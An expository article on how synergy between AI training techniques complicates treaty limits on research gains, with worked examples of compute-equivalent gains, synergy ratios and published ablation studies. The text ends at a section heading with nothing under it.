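# Synergistic training techniques and the attribution of combined capability gains

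## Why limits on research gains have to deal with combinations

Training techniques are the methods developers use to turn data and computing power into an AI model, such as the optimizer that adjusts the model's internal numbers, the normalization step that keeps those numbers in a stable range, and the filter that removes poor text from the training data. Two techniques are synergistic when they improve a model more together than their separate effects would suggest. Synergy complicates any rule that would restrict research according to how much it improves a model, because there is no obvious way to divide a joint gain between the techniques that produced it.

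Limits on research gains come up in the debate over how governments could slow or halt the development of more capable AI. Most proposals start with compute, the total amount of arithmetic in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Large runs need thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a detailed draft treaty from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

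### Better algorithms under a fixed compute limit

A compute cap limits one input to AI progress and leaves algorithms and data unrestricted. If a researcher finds an optimizer that reaches a given level of performance with half the usual compute, a developer who stays just under the cap can legally train a model that would previously have required about twice the permitted amount.

How quickly does this happen? The figure that governance papers usually cite, about 3× less compute each year for the same result, goes back to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of English text. To these they fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data, with an added term for the passage of time:

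L = (A / N^α) · e^(−a·t) + (B / D^β) · e^(−b·t)

L is the error, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D the amount of training data and t the time in years. The constants a and b capture algorithmic progress. As t grows, the same N and D give a lower error, as if the model were larger and the data more plentiful. "Effective" parameters double every (α/a)·ln 2 years and effective data every (β/b)·ln 2 years. Compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of these two growth rates.

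In Ho and colleagues' preferred version of the formula, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every 8.4 months, or falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from 6.3× down to 1.8× a year. The version they published at the NeurIPS conference has a wider interval of 2 to 22 months at 90% confidence, or from 64× down to about 1.5× a year. The familiar 3× is therefore a central value in a very broad range. It describes the initial training of language models up to 2023 and excludes the later stages of training that have since become important.

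Other researchers have questioned even the central value. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers choose how much compute to use partly based on how good their algorithms are. If the dataset does not record algorithm quality, the fit cannot cleanly separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of more compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without well-known innovations of the period. They could account for a gain of less than 10×, while the Ho estimate implies 22,000× for the whole decade. When they extrapolated to the much larger training runs of 2023, their total rose to 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year.

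Most of that total came from two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the run. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one step at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind current language models. The other was a better division of compute between model size and data. This weakens the case against relying on compute caps. If the big algorithmic gains only show up in big runs, a cap on the size of runs also holds back some of those gains. Gundlach and colleagues draw this conclusion too, and add that a cap could make such innovations harder to discover.

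Monitoring chip clusters is probably not enough to keep the cap effective. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, returned to the subject in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). That paper cites *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which surveyed the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of these innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft requires monitoring only for chip clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. A good deal of useful research would therefore fall below the threshold, though Scher also notes that many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in large ones.

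If the compute needed to train a given model falls 3× a year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and would then need no approval under the draft. At 2.1× a year this would take a little over six years, perhaps longer, since that figure is based on budgets that kept growing. The true rate could also be faster, as *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the current range of estimates as 3× to 60× a year. The drafters have in mind a halt that may last decades. Although the rate is uncertain, at any of these figures a fixed cap would lose its effect well within that time.

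### What Article VIII restricts

This is why the MIRI draft pairs its compute limits with limits on research. Article VIII covers research that would undermine verification of the treaty or materially advance AI toward superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Paragraph 1(a) restricts improvements to methods for training general-purpose AI systems if they would "significantly increase" capabilities toward superintelligent performance or "dramatically reduce" the computational resources needed to develop such systems. Other items in the paragraph cover better chips and training spread across unmonitored sites. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, remains unrestricted as long as it does not advance general capabilities.

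Restricted research falls into two classes. Controlled Research may continue, but the state where it takes place must monitor it and open it to review by the Research Controls division of the treaty's technical body. No one may conduct Banned Research, and each state must prevent it within its borders. The division decides which class work belongs in, and can propose changes to the boundary between the classes and to the definition of restricted research as circumstances change.

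Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but give three reasons for doing it here. The first is steady progress. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year, inspectors have to watch ever smaller chip clusters, until home computers become a concern. The second is that a sudden jump could arrive with little warning. Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer alone cut compute requirements 7.2× (their interval, 3.3× to 45.7×, is again wide), equal to about two years of average progress. The third is that some approach to AI other than deep learning might succeed with far less compute, in which case limits on large training runs would not cover it.

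These reasons call for different amounts of precision. An official can recognise another breakthrough like the Transformer without a numerical threshold, at least once its effect is plain. Gradual progress is harder to judge because it consists of many modest improvements, and someone has to decide which are small enough to allow. Article VIII sets no numerical threshold for this. Its terms "significantly" and "dramatically" leave the decision to the Research Controls division, which can then treat cases on their merits, but a researcher whose optimizer saves a sixth of the compute could not tell from the text whether she may continue her work.

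No existing law or published proposal appears to set a numerical limit on research gains. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Any numerical thresholds in those proposals apply to total compute, processing speed or numbers of chips, not to improvements in efficiency. Scher's paper on verification deliberately takes no position on which research a treaty should restrict, and Barnett also leaves the exact scope of research restrictions aside. The numerical rule in the example below is therefore hypothetical, but an official applying the draft's wording would still have to compare gains somehow, and would have the same trouble with combinations even without a numerical limit.

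### How to put a number on a gain

Here, a technique is one identifiable change to how a model is trained, and a recipe is the complete set of techniques and settings in one training run. For example, Gundlach and colleagues compared a "Modern Transformer" with a "Retro Transformer" in which they reverted four components to older versions, so the two recipes differ by four techniques. The baseline recipe is the reference for measuring gains. If it needs 1,000 units of compute to reach a certain error, an improved recipe reaches the same error with fewer than 1,000.

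The usual measure of improvement is the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG: the factor by which the baseline's compute would have to grow to match the improved recipe. If the baseline reaches a given performance with compute C, and the improved recipe reaches it with C′, then

CEG = C / C′

A training recipe that needs 500 units of compute where the baseline needs 1,000 has a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 2×. The measure works for both halves of paragraph 1(a). A reduction in compute is already a CEG, and one can express a rise in capability at fixed compute as the extra compute the baseline would have needed to match it.

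A gain threshold is the CEG above which research would count as restricted. The example in the coming sections uses a threshold of 1.30×, so research would count as restricted if it reduced the requirement from 1,000 units to less than about 769.

Researchers measure a CEG by running ablations, which are experiments that add, remove or revert techniques to see what each contributes. They train one model with a technique and one without it, keep the rest of the recipe the same, and compare how much compute each model needs to reach the same error. If the model without the technique needs 10% more compute, the technique has a CEG of 1.10× in that recipe.

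The phrase "in that recipe" matters because a CEG depends on the baseline and on the scale at which it is measured. In the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9× at an easy performance target and 29× at a more demanding one. They also describe a series of ever larger Transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. The gain of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2× when measured against an ordinary Transformer. A legal threshold of 1.30× would therefore mean very little without a specified baseline recipe and amount of compute.

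Historical estimates don't help with individual techniques either. Ho and colleagues fitted a trend over many years and many models, and Epoch AI, the research institute where most of them worked, acknowledges that the study cannot reliably estimate the effect of specific innovations. The estimate of 3× a year is a reason to worry about research in general, but it doesn't show which research to stop.

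### Two techniques and one threshold

Suppose a regulator has settled on a baseline recipe, a scale and a threshold of 1.30×. Adding technique A alone to the baseline gives a gain of 1.05×, adding technique B alone gives 1.10×, and adding both gives 1.50×. The last column of the table converts each gain into the time the field would have needed to achieve it at the historical pace, using the 8.4-month halving time from Ho and colleagues.

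| Recipe | CEG | Compute for the same result | Historical progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.00× | 1,000 units | none |
| Baseline with A | 1.05× | 952 units | about 18 days |
| Baseline with B | 1.10× | 909 units | about 5 weeks |
| Gain threshold | 1.30× | 769 units | about 3 months |
| Baseline with A and B | 1.50× | 667 units | about 5 months |

Neither technique comes near the threshold on its own, and multiplying their separate gains gives only 1.155×. A regulator who had tested A and B one at a time would therefore have had good reason to allow both, even though the recipe that combines them is well above the threshold.

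Limits on single techniques would have trouble with combinations even without synergy. Four legal techniques with a gain of 1.29× each multiply to about 2.8× if they do not interfere with one another, which is a year of progress at the historical rate. The regulator can anticipate this because each technique has a stable value, and could lower the threshold or keep a running total. A running total does not work for A and B, because B has no stable value to add. It is worth 1.10× to a developer who lacks A, and about 1.43× (1.50 divided by 1.05) to a developer who already has it.

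If one laboratory publishes A, a second publishes B a year later, and a third reads both papers and trains a model with the two together, it is unclear which laboratory crossed the threshold. The second laboratory's technique took the possible total past 1.30×, but only because the first had already published. If they had published in the reverse order, the first laboratory's technique would have done so. The third laboratory invented neither technique, but it was the only one to produce a recipe above the threshold. Identifying which laboratory crossed it matters in practice under a treaty like MIRI's, which also forbids states to assist or share Banned Research.

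The other question is whether a research restriction should cover what the third laboratory did, which was to combine two techniques that anyone was free to use. If it should, developers can't rely on a list of approved techniques, which the MIRI draft suggests for the runs it supervises, to know what is safe to build. If it shouldn't, developers can lawfully combine the techniques to reach 1.50×, even though the regulator's threshold is 1.30×.

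## What counts as synergy between training techniques

Whether a joint gain of 1.50× is surprising depends on the gain expected from combining A and B. The usual expectation is the product of their individual compute-equivalent gains (CEGs), here 1.155×. This would be correct if each technique cut the compute requirement by the same proportion regardless of the rest of the recipe.

The synergy ratio compares the actual joint gain with this expectation:

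S = G(AB) / (G(A) × G(B))

G(A) is the CEG of the baseline recipe with A added, G(B) is the same for B, and G(AB) is the CEG with both. All three need the same baseline and the same amount of compute. A ratio above 1 means synergy, a ratio of exactly 1 means independence, and a ratio below 1 means overlap. In the running example S is 1.50/1.155, or about 1.30. (It is a coincidence that the gain threshold is also 1.30×. The threshold applies to the total gain over the baseline, while S compares the total with a prediction.)

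Two data filters overlap when they remove mostly the same bad documents. Each might give 1.10× alone, but the two together only 1.12×, for a ratio of 0.93.

The ratio also measures how much each technique changes the value of the other. A is worth 1.05× on the baseline and 1.36× in a recipe that has B, an increase by a factor of 1.30. B goes from 1.10× to 1.43×, also a factor of 1.30. The two factors are always arithmetically equal, so the ratio cannot show that one technique caused the synergy and the other merely benefited.

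Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the separate gains can be subtracted from the joint gain. The natural logs of the separate gains are 0.049 and 0.095, and the log of the joint gain is 0.405. That leaves 0.261, nearly two thirds of the joint gain on this scale, which neither technique produces alone.

Measured values of S will almost never be exactly 1. If each of the three CEGs has an independent error of 2%, S has an error of about 3.5%. A measured value of 1.03 would therefore be no evidence of synergy, while 1.30 would be hard to attribute to measurement error.

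### Three techniques, and what economists call complementarity

With three techniques, testing every pair is not enough. Take techniques P, Q and R, each worth 1.10× alone. Each pair gives 1.21×, which is exactly 1.10 × 1.10, so all three pairs look independent. Multiplication predicts 1.33× for the three together, but suppose the actual gain is 1.80×. The part of a triple's gain that neither the single techniques nor the pairs account for is

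T = (G(PQR) × G(P) × G(Q) × G(R)) / (G(PQ) × G(PR) × G(QR))

which comes to about 1.35 here. A regulator who had tested each technique and each pair would have seen nothing above 1.21×, and would have had no warning of a recipe far over the 1.30× threshold.

Economists have studied the same problem in firms, where one change to a factory may be profitable only when made with others. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, modelled the move from mass production to flexible factories that make many products and respond quickly to the market. Their method suits training techniques because it does not require smooth or finely divisible choices, and a recipe usually either includes a given normalization step or omits it.

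Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, give the definition in full. Activities are complements if doing more of some of them raises the return to doing more of the others. The mathematical name for this property is supermodularity. A function f is supermodular if, for any two options x and y,

f(x) − f(x ∧ y) ≤ f(x ∨ y) − f(y)

For recipes, x ∧ y contains only the techniques that x and y share, and x ∨ y contains every technique found in either. If x is the baseline with A and y is the baseline with B, the condition becomes

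f(A) − f(baseline) ≤ f(AB) − f(B)

This means that A adds at least as much when B is present as when it is absent. If f is the logarithm of the CEG, the condition rearranges to S ≥ 1. For two techniques, synergy is therefore strict complementarity on the log scale.

This also explains the puzzle of P, Q and R. Milgrom and Roberts point out that one can check for supermodularity two variables at a time, holding the others fixed. The result goes back to the mathematician Donald Topkis, and Yildiz proves it in *Supermodularity*, a set of MIT lecture slides based on Milgrom's lectures. The pairwise condition has to hold at every setting of the other variables, and the tests above covered only the setting where the third technique was absent. With R already in the recipe, the ratio for P and Q is (1.80 × 1.10) / (1.21 × 1.21), or 1.35, which shows clear synergy.

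A full check takes a lot of compute because ten techniques, each included or omitted, make 1,024 possible recipes. The baseline, the ten single additions and the 45 pairs account for only 56 of them.

Milgrom and Roberts also describe a case in which each change makes things worse on its own but all of them together make things better. They used this to explain why firms outside Japan often gained little from copying one Japanese management practice at a time, while some that adopted many at once did well. They call their essay interpretive and offer no formal model of the Japanese economy, so it supports the logic better than the historical explanation. The logic matters for a regulator because techniques that failed when tested alone would look like the safest ones to permit, yet some of them could work in combination.

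They also caution against treating each choice as having only two options, since leaving out important alternatives can invalidate the analysis. The same problem can arise when comparing training techniques. An optimizer has a learning rate and other settings, and two techniques may seem to clash only because nobody adjusted those settings for the combination.

### The verdict depends on the measure

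The definition of complementarity doesn't specify f, and whether two techniques count as complements can depend on that choice. For example, one technique might give a 2× gain alone, another 3×, and the two together 5×. If f is the CEG itself, they are complements, because the first technique raises the CEG by 1 when added to the baseline (from 1 to 2) and by 2 when added to a recipe that already has the second (from 3 to 5). If f is the log of the CEG, they overlap, because 5× is less than the 6× they would give together if their separate gains multiplied.

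Benchmark scores have the same problem. Suppose a model answers 40% of test questions correctly at baseline, 50% with one technique, 60% with another, and 72% with both. The table gives three reasonable ways to predict the joint score from the other scores.

| Rule for combining | Predicted score | Actual score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the points gained (10 + 20) | 70 | 72 | Synergy |
| Multiply the proportional rises in score (1.25 × 1.50) | 75 | 72 | Overlap |
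| Multiply the proportional falls in error (0.83 × 0.67) | 67 | 72 | Synergy |

The models are the same in every row. None of the three rules is correct in general, but a regulator whose threshold is stated as a CEG has to use that measure and convert scores into compute. This requires knowing how the baseline's score rises with compute.

If the baseline gains 10 points each time its compute doubles, the separate gains are 2× and 4×, and 72% corresponds to about 9.2×. Multiplying the separate gains gives 8×, so there is mild synergy, as in the first row. Adding points and multiplying CEGs lead to the same verdict whenever a score rises by equal steps with each doubling. But if the baseline improved faster above 60% and needed only 7× the compute to reach 72%, the same four scores would mean overlap.

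The choice of measure has already come up in policy. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that AI developers agree on common limits, based partly on perplexity, that they would not cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and its logarithm is the loss, the prediction error that training tries to reduce. On OpenAI's main internal test, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, so a small drop in loss can mark a large change in ability. The loss also has an unknown floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, and OpenAI expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach it.

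The loss floor, which is the loss that more compute can't remove, affects whether techniques are judged synergistic. Suppose the reducible loss, the part above the floor, shrinks by a fifth each time compute doubles. Suppose also that two techniques each match the effect of doubling compute, and together match the effect of quadrupling it. Measured in compute, they are independent. Either one alone takes the reducible loss from 1.00 to 0.80, and the two together take it to 0.64. Adding their separate reductions predicts 0.60, so anyone using that method would report overlap.

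One can often find a measure on which synergy disappears. If each technique helps on its own and the pair does better than either, one can relabel the four results so that the effects add up exactly, for example as 0, 1, 2 and 3. This is true of A and B. Their synergy is real on the CEG scale, where the threshold lies, but it could disappear on another measure that ranks the four recipes in the same order.

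The exception is the case Milgrom and Roberts describe, where each technique does harm alone but the two together help. A change of scale that preserves the order of the scores cannot turn a loss into a gain, so the synergy remains on every such scale. The same is true if each technique alone has no effect.

Yildiz mentions a weaker kind of complementarity, which requires only that doing one thing not turn the other from profitable to unprofitable. Changes of scale don't affect this condition, but it is too weak for a gain threshold. The two overlapping filters would satisfy it because each still helps a little when the other is present.

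### Seven models crossed with seven datasets

A recent small-scale experiment shows these difficulties in real data. The researchers took one openly published model design for each year from 2019 to 2025, starting with GPT-2 and ending with OLMo-2. Each design combined an architecture, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and other settings. They paired these designs with seven public text datasets from the same period, ranging from OpenWebText (web pages linked from Reddit) to the much larger and more carefully filtered UltraFineWeb. They trained a model for each of the 49 combinations, using 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP each, and scored the models on OLMES, which pools ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

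To test for independence they fitted a simple formula:

score = average + effect of the model package + effect of the dataset

It explained 88% of the variance in the scores. The researchers concluded that gains from better models and better data are mostly independent, and that few improvements to one rely on a particular improvement to the other.

That conclusion is plausible, though 88% is weaker support than it seems. Each of the 49 combinations had only one training run, from a single random starting point, so the remaining 12% mixes interaction with noise that can't be separated from it. The true share of interaction could be well under 12%.

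However, an additive formula can explain most of the variance even when synergy is strong. Fitted to the four CEGs of the running example (1.00, 1.05, 1.10 and 1.50), it explains about 80%, because the average effects of A and B include much of the extra gain from combining them. Four results are easier to fit than 49, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Still, a regulator can't treat a high percentage as proof that no combination stands out.

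At least one combination in the grid behaved oddly. The researchers' version of GPT-3 became unstable when they trained it on the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions. The instability could be a true interaction between model and data or the result of a fault in their implementation.

By contrast, the compute figures, taken at face value, suggest a very large overlap between model and data improvements. At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the researchers estimated that six years of model improvements gave a 3.7× gain and six years of data improvements gave 12.0×, which multiply to about 44×. Their direct estimate of the joint improvement was 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. The synergy ratio would then be 15/44, or 0.34.

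The ratio is valid only if all three gains are measured from the same baseline. The joint figure compares the 2019 model package on the 2019 dataset with the 2025 package on the 2025 dataset. Each separate figure comes from changing only the package or only the dataset, and the written account doesn't specify which year's version of the other was held fixed.

This could reverse the finding. Suppose they had compared the models on a modern dataset and the datasets with a modern model. In the running example, that is like measuring A in a recipe that already has B (1.36×) and B in one that already has A (1.43×). Those gains multiply to 1.95×, well above the joint 1.50×, so a synergistic pair would look like an overlapping one. A product three times the joint gain therefore indicates strong overlap if the separate gains start from 2019, and strong synergy if they start from 2025. The grid of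 scores at least has a single reference point, so it is better evidence about interaction than the three compute figures.

Two improvements can have additive effects on a benchmark score and still overlap in compute gains, even when one baseline is used throughout. This can happen because a weak model's score on multiple-choice tests may rise slowly at first and faster later. If the baseline needs two doublings of compute for its first five points and only one for the next five, a model improvement worth five points has a CEG of 4×, and so does a data improvement worth five points. If together they add exactly ten points, the joint gain is three doublings, or 8×, rather than the 16× expected from multiplying the separate gains.

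The researchers report ranges of one standard deviation for the yearly gains: 1.19× to 1.29× for models, 1.45× to 1.57× for data, and 1.49× to 1.65× for both together. Over six years, the joint gain would be between about 11× and 20×, while multiplying the separate gains gives 26× at the low ends of their ranges and 69× at the high ends. These ranges don't overlap, which suggests that noise alone does not explain the gap. However, the researchers believe the real uncertainty on the model side is larger than the reported ranges, because they could only partly tune the learning rate and could tune hardly any other settings.

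Two of their estimates, for the GPT-NeoX model and for the Pile, also rely on extending a curve beyond the measured runs. Both fall in the middle of the period, so they affect the year-by-year path more than the comparison between 2019 and 2025. How GPT-NeoX compares with GPT-2 again depends on the measure. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, GPT-NeoX scored worse on the benchmarks but had a lower loss on a separate collection of web text.

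Applying these results to the runs that a treaty would regulate requires a longer extrapolation. The largest runs here used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the 10²⁴ cap in the MIRI draft. The experiment also compared whole packages, and each model package contains many techniques. If two changes inside OLMo-2 depend heavily on each other, their synergy is included in the single figure for that package and cannot be isolated using the grid.

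### When the gain comes from the size of the run

People can also mistake scale dependence for synergy. A technique is scale-dependent if its own gain changes with the amount of training compute, even when nothing else in the recipe changes. For example, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute in the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) classifies techniques by how their benefits change with compute. Compute-independent techniques give similar gains at low and high compute. Compute-dependent techniques help little or even do harm at low compute, but give large benefits at high compute. The paper treats this difference as a continuum.

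Multi-query attention reduces the memory that a model needs while it processes text. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) recounts that researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, and saw little benefit. It became important once models grew, and this did not require a second technique.

Their experiments only partly support the distinction. On a small version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters, the compute-dependent techniques they tried made little difference or reduced performance. On a larger model, these techniques matched the baseline. The trend is in the expected direction, but the team did not observe the large benefit in their own experiments and relied on other people's published results for it. They also kept the data fixed, so they did not test how models and data interact.

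Layer normalization, rotary position embeddings (which tell the model each word's position) and FlashAttention (a faster way of computing the same attention step) are compute-independent techniques that together gave a gain of about 3.5×. Whether they are synergistic depends on how much each gives alone. If each gave 1.5×, their product would be 3.4×, and the three would be close to independent. If each gave 1.2×, their product would be 1.7×, leaving about half the total unexplained.

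A related mistake is to credit one technique with the gain from a whole recipe. Sanderson and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, performed similarly to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with about one-eleventh of the GPU hours. They mention 11× as a rough estimate of the gain from mixture-of-experts but warn that the models also differ in chips and other techniques. They prefer a figure of about 7×, from an experiment that matched the computation per piece of text. They class the design as compute-dependent, whereas Gundlach and colleagues describe its gain over an ordinary Transformer as a steady 2×.

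Scale dependence is also, in a sense, a form of complementarity, with compute as one of the two activities. Josephson makes this point when he describes hardware and algorithms as complements. The difference between scale dependence and synergy between techniques still matters for a research restriction, because a compute cap can hold back a technique that works only in large runs but doesn't stop two techniques from reinforcing each other at every size.

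A gain that grows with scale can easily be mistaken for synergy. Suppose a regulator tests A and B separately in small runs and finds gains of 1.05× and 1.10×, and a developer then reports 1.50× for both in a large run. This looks like the running example, but if A's own gain rises to 1.36× in large runs while B's stays at 1.10×, the two multiply to 1.50× and there is no synergy. A alone would then be over the threshold in any large run. Telling these cases apart requires training all four recipes (the baseline, A, B and both) at the larger size, where each run costs the most.

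## How techniques come to depend on one another in training

A technique can help little in one training recipe and a lot in another for several reasons. It may face an obstacle that only another technique removes, or it may use up a limited resource that another technique also needs. Some changes make a model worse until a later change builds on them, and what a model learns in one stage of training affects how much it can gain from the next. Researchers have tested each of these mechanisms, mostly on small models, and the older examples come from image recognition.

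In such experiments, poor tuning can easily look like synergy. A new technique often works best with different settings from the baseline, and an experimenter who doesn't change them will measure too small a gain. Suppose the regulator in the running example measured 1.05× for A and 1.10× for B with the baseline's learning rate (the size of the optimizer's steps), and that a better learning rate would have given 1.25× and 1.20×. The tuned gains multiply to 1.50×, so a developer who reaches 1.50× with a well-tuned combination has found no synergy.

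A fair comparison gives each recipe its own best settings. If C(X, h) is the compute that recipe X needs with settings h, the fair CEG is

G*(X) = min C(baseline, h) / min C(X, h)

where each minimum is over all settings h. Keeping the baseline's best settings for X can only raise the denominator, and so understate the gain. True synergy is what remains when all the gains in the synergy ratio are measured this way.

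### Larger models that need stronger regularization

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how to get the best language model from a fixed amount of text when compute is unlimited. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text (a token is a word or part of a word).

One can use extra compute on the same text by making more passes over it or by training a larger model. Both eventually led to overfitting, in which a model fits its training text more closely but gets worse at predicting new text. A 300-million-parameter model improved over the first few passes and then got worse. Raising the parameter count about tenfold lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and the largest model did worse than the 600-million-parameter model.

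The remedy was stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. It is a form of regularization, the general name for methods that discourage overfitting. Developers commonly set its strength to 0.1. Kim and colleagues found that the best strength was 0.8 for their smallest model, 1.6 for the next and 3.2 for the two largest. With these values every increase in size helped, and the best number of passes doubled at each size. The loss followed the curve

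loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The first term shrinks towards zero as the model grows, so 3.43 is the estimated limit for a single model.

They then added ensembling, training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Each model starts from different random values and goes through the text in a different order, so it may learn patterns that the others miss. In the table, data efficiency is how many times as much data the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss.

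| Recipe | Estimated lowest loss | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weight decay, best size and number of passes | 3.75 | 1× |
| Tuned weight decay, one very large model | 3.43 | 2.29× |
| Tuned weight decay, many very large models | 3.17 | 5.17× |

The last two rows extrapolate to models of unlimited size and, for the ensemble, an unlimited number of models. Among the models the team trained, a single 1.4-billion-parameter model reached 2.09× and an ensemble of five reached 3.75×.

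On their own, larger models added almost nothing, and repeated passes helped only up to a point. Stronger weight decay did more. A single 300-million-parameter model with tuned settings reached a loss of 3.57, which was better than the standard recipe at any size. There is no comparable figure for ensembling alone, because the team built its ensembles from models with tuned weight decay. Ensembling multiplied the data efficiency of the regularized recipe by about 2.26 (5.17 divided by 2.29), but that is not enough to calculate a synergy ratio for the whole combination.

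The effect of model size depends on the strength of weight decay. Going from 600 million to 1.4 billion parameters makes the model worse at a strength of 0.1 but better at the tuned strength. Because the effect changes direction, rescaling the performance measure cannot remove this interaction. Kim and colleagues also used 0.8, the best value for the smallest model, at every size while retuning the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The loss then no longer fell steadily as models grew.

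Whether this is synergy depends on whether stronger weight decay counts as a technique or a setting. The standard recipe already includes weight decay, and only its value changed. A regulator who treats that value as a setting would adjust it for each model size and find that larger models help without any second technique. If the baseline recipe instead fixes it at 0.1, the same results show that larger models and stronger weight decay work far better together. The 1.4-billion-parameter model also had an unusual shape, with 16 layers compared with 24 in the 600-million-parameter model, which may have contributed to its poor result. The team doubts that this mattered much, since tuning the weight decay was enough to correct the problem.

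Ensembling needed retuning too. The estimated limit for an ensemble was 3.34 with the settings that were best for a single 300-million-parameter model, and 3.27 with about half the weight decay and twice as many passes. These were improvements of 0.23 and 0.30 over the single model's 3.57, so an experimenter who skipped the retuning would have missed nearly a quarter of the gain.

Ensembling does not always depend on strong weight decay. When Kim and colleagues continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text, extra weight decay did not help, but an ensemble of eight models still raised the average score on three mathematics tests from 35.8% to 40.6%.

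An ensemble of eight models also takes eight times as much compute to run as a single member, which could make it useless in practice. Distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, removes much of this obstacle. The team trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight, and this model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

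The 5.17× figure measures a saving in data and is weak evidence about the CEG. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each need nearly 12 times as much compute per pass as one model with 600 million. Under a fixed compute limit, the combination could do worse than the baseline.

### Techniques that share an allowance

Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting ResNets*, found a different kind of dependence when they retrained a family of image-recognition networks from 2015 with newer methods. Several of these methods are forms of regularization. RandAugment distorts the training images at random, label smoothing trains the network to be slightly less than certain of the correct label, and dropout switches off parts of the network at random during training. Too much regularization is harmful because it stops the network from learning useful patterns.

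The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50, a 50-layer ResNet, on held-out photographs from the ImageNet collection. Each figure is an average of two runs.

| Other regularization | Weight decay 0.0001 | Weight decay 0.00004 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| RandAugment and label smoothing | 82.4% | 82.3% |
| RandAugment, label smoothing and dropout | 82.2% | 82.7% |

Adding dropout alone to the recipe that scores 82.4% lowers accuracy to 82.2%, and weakening the weight decay alone lowers it to 82.3%. Doing both raises it to 82.7%. Milgrom and Roberts described the same pattern in firms.

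A simple formula explains most of this. Suppose accuracy depends on the total amount of regularization, r, and is highest at some amount r*:

accuracy = best accuracy − (r − r*)²

If a recipe is already at r*, adding one unit of dropout lowers the score by one point, and so does removing one unit of weight decay. Doing both leaves r unchanged, so it should not lower the score. In the experiment, doing both raised the score by 0.3 points, which suggests that the unit of dropout helped slightly more than the unit of weight decay it replaced.

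A regulator whose baseline has the weaker weight decay could count the same results as overlap. Adding dropout to that baseline gains 0.4 points and strengthening its weight decay gains 0.1, but making both changes loses 0.1. Dropout is therefore synergistic with weakening the weight decay and overlaps with strengthening it.

Here the apparent synergy comes mostly from not retuning weight decay. When each recipe uses the better of the two weight-decay values, dropout raises accuracy from 82.4% to 82.7%. With weight decay fixed at 0.0001, dropout seems to lower accuracy. The 200-layer version, ResNet-200, follows a similar pattern when the team adds both dropout and stochastic depth, which skips whole layers at random. Together they raise accuracy by 0.1 points with weight decay fixed and 0.3 points with it adjusted. These differences are small for averages of two runs, so the agreement between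 the two networks is better evidence than any single figure.

The shared allowance can also be compute. Tan and Le, in *EfficientNet* (2019), looked at three ways to enlarge an image network: more layers (depth), more channels in each layer (width) and sharper input images (resolution). When they increased only the width, accuracy soon levelled off. Width scaling did much better, for the same amount of computation, in a network that was twice as deep and used sharper images. They proposed scaling all three together:

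depth = α^φ, width = β^φ, resolution = γ^φ

The number φ controls how much extra compute the network uses, and the constants α, β and γ divide it among the three dimensions.

Bello and colleagues agreed that the balance mattered but disagreed about the right proportions. They trained networks across a wide range of widths, depths and resolutions for 350 epochs (passes over the data), whereas some earlier scaling rules came from small models or short runs. They recommended adding depth where overfitting is a risk and width otherwise, and raising resolution more slowly than *EfficientNet* did. The dependence between the three dimensions looks like true synergy, since enlarging one alone gave poor returns. The proportions, however, are settings that depend on the training regime, so a developer who kept the *EfficientNet* proportions in a different regime would underestimate what a larger network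 could do.

### Changes that do harm at first

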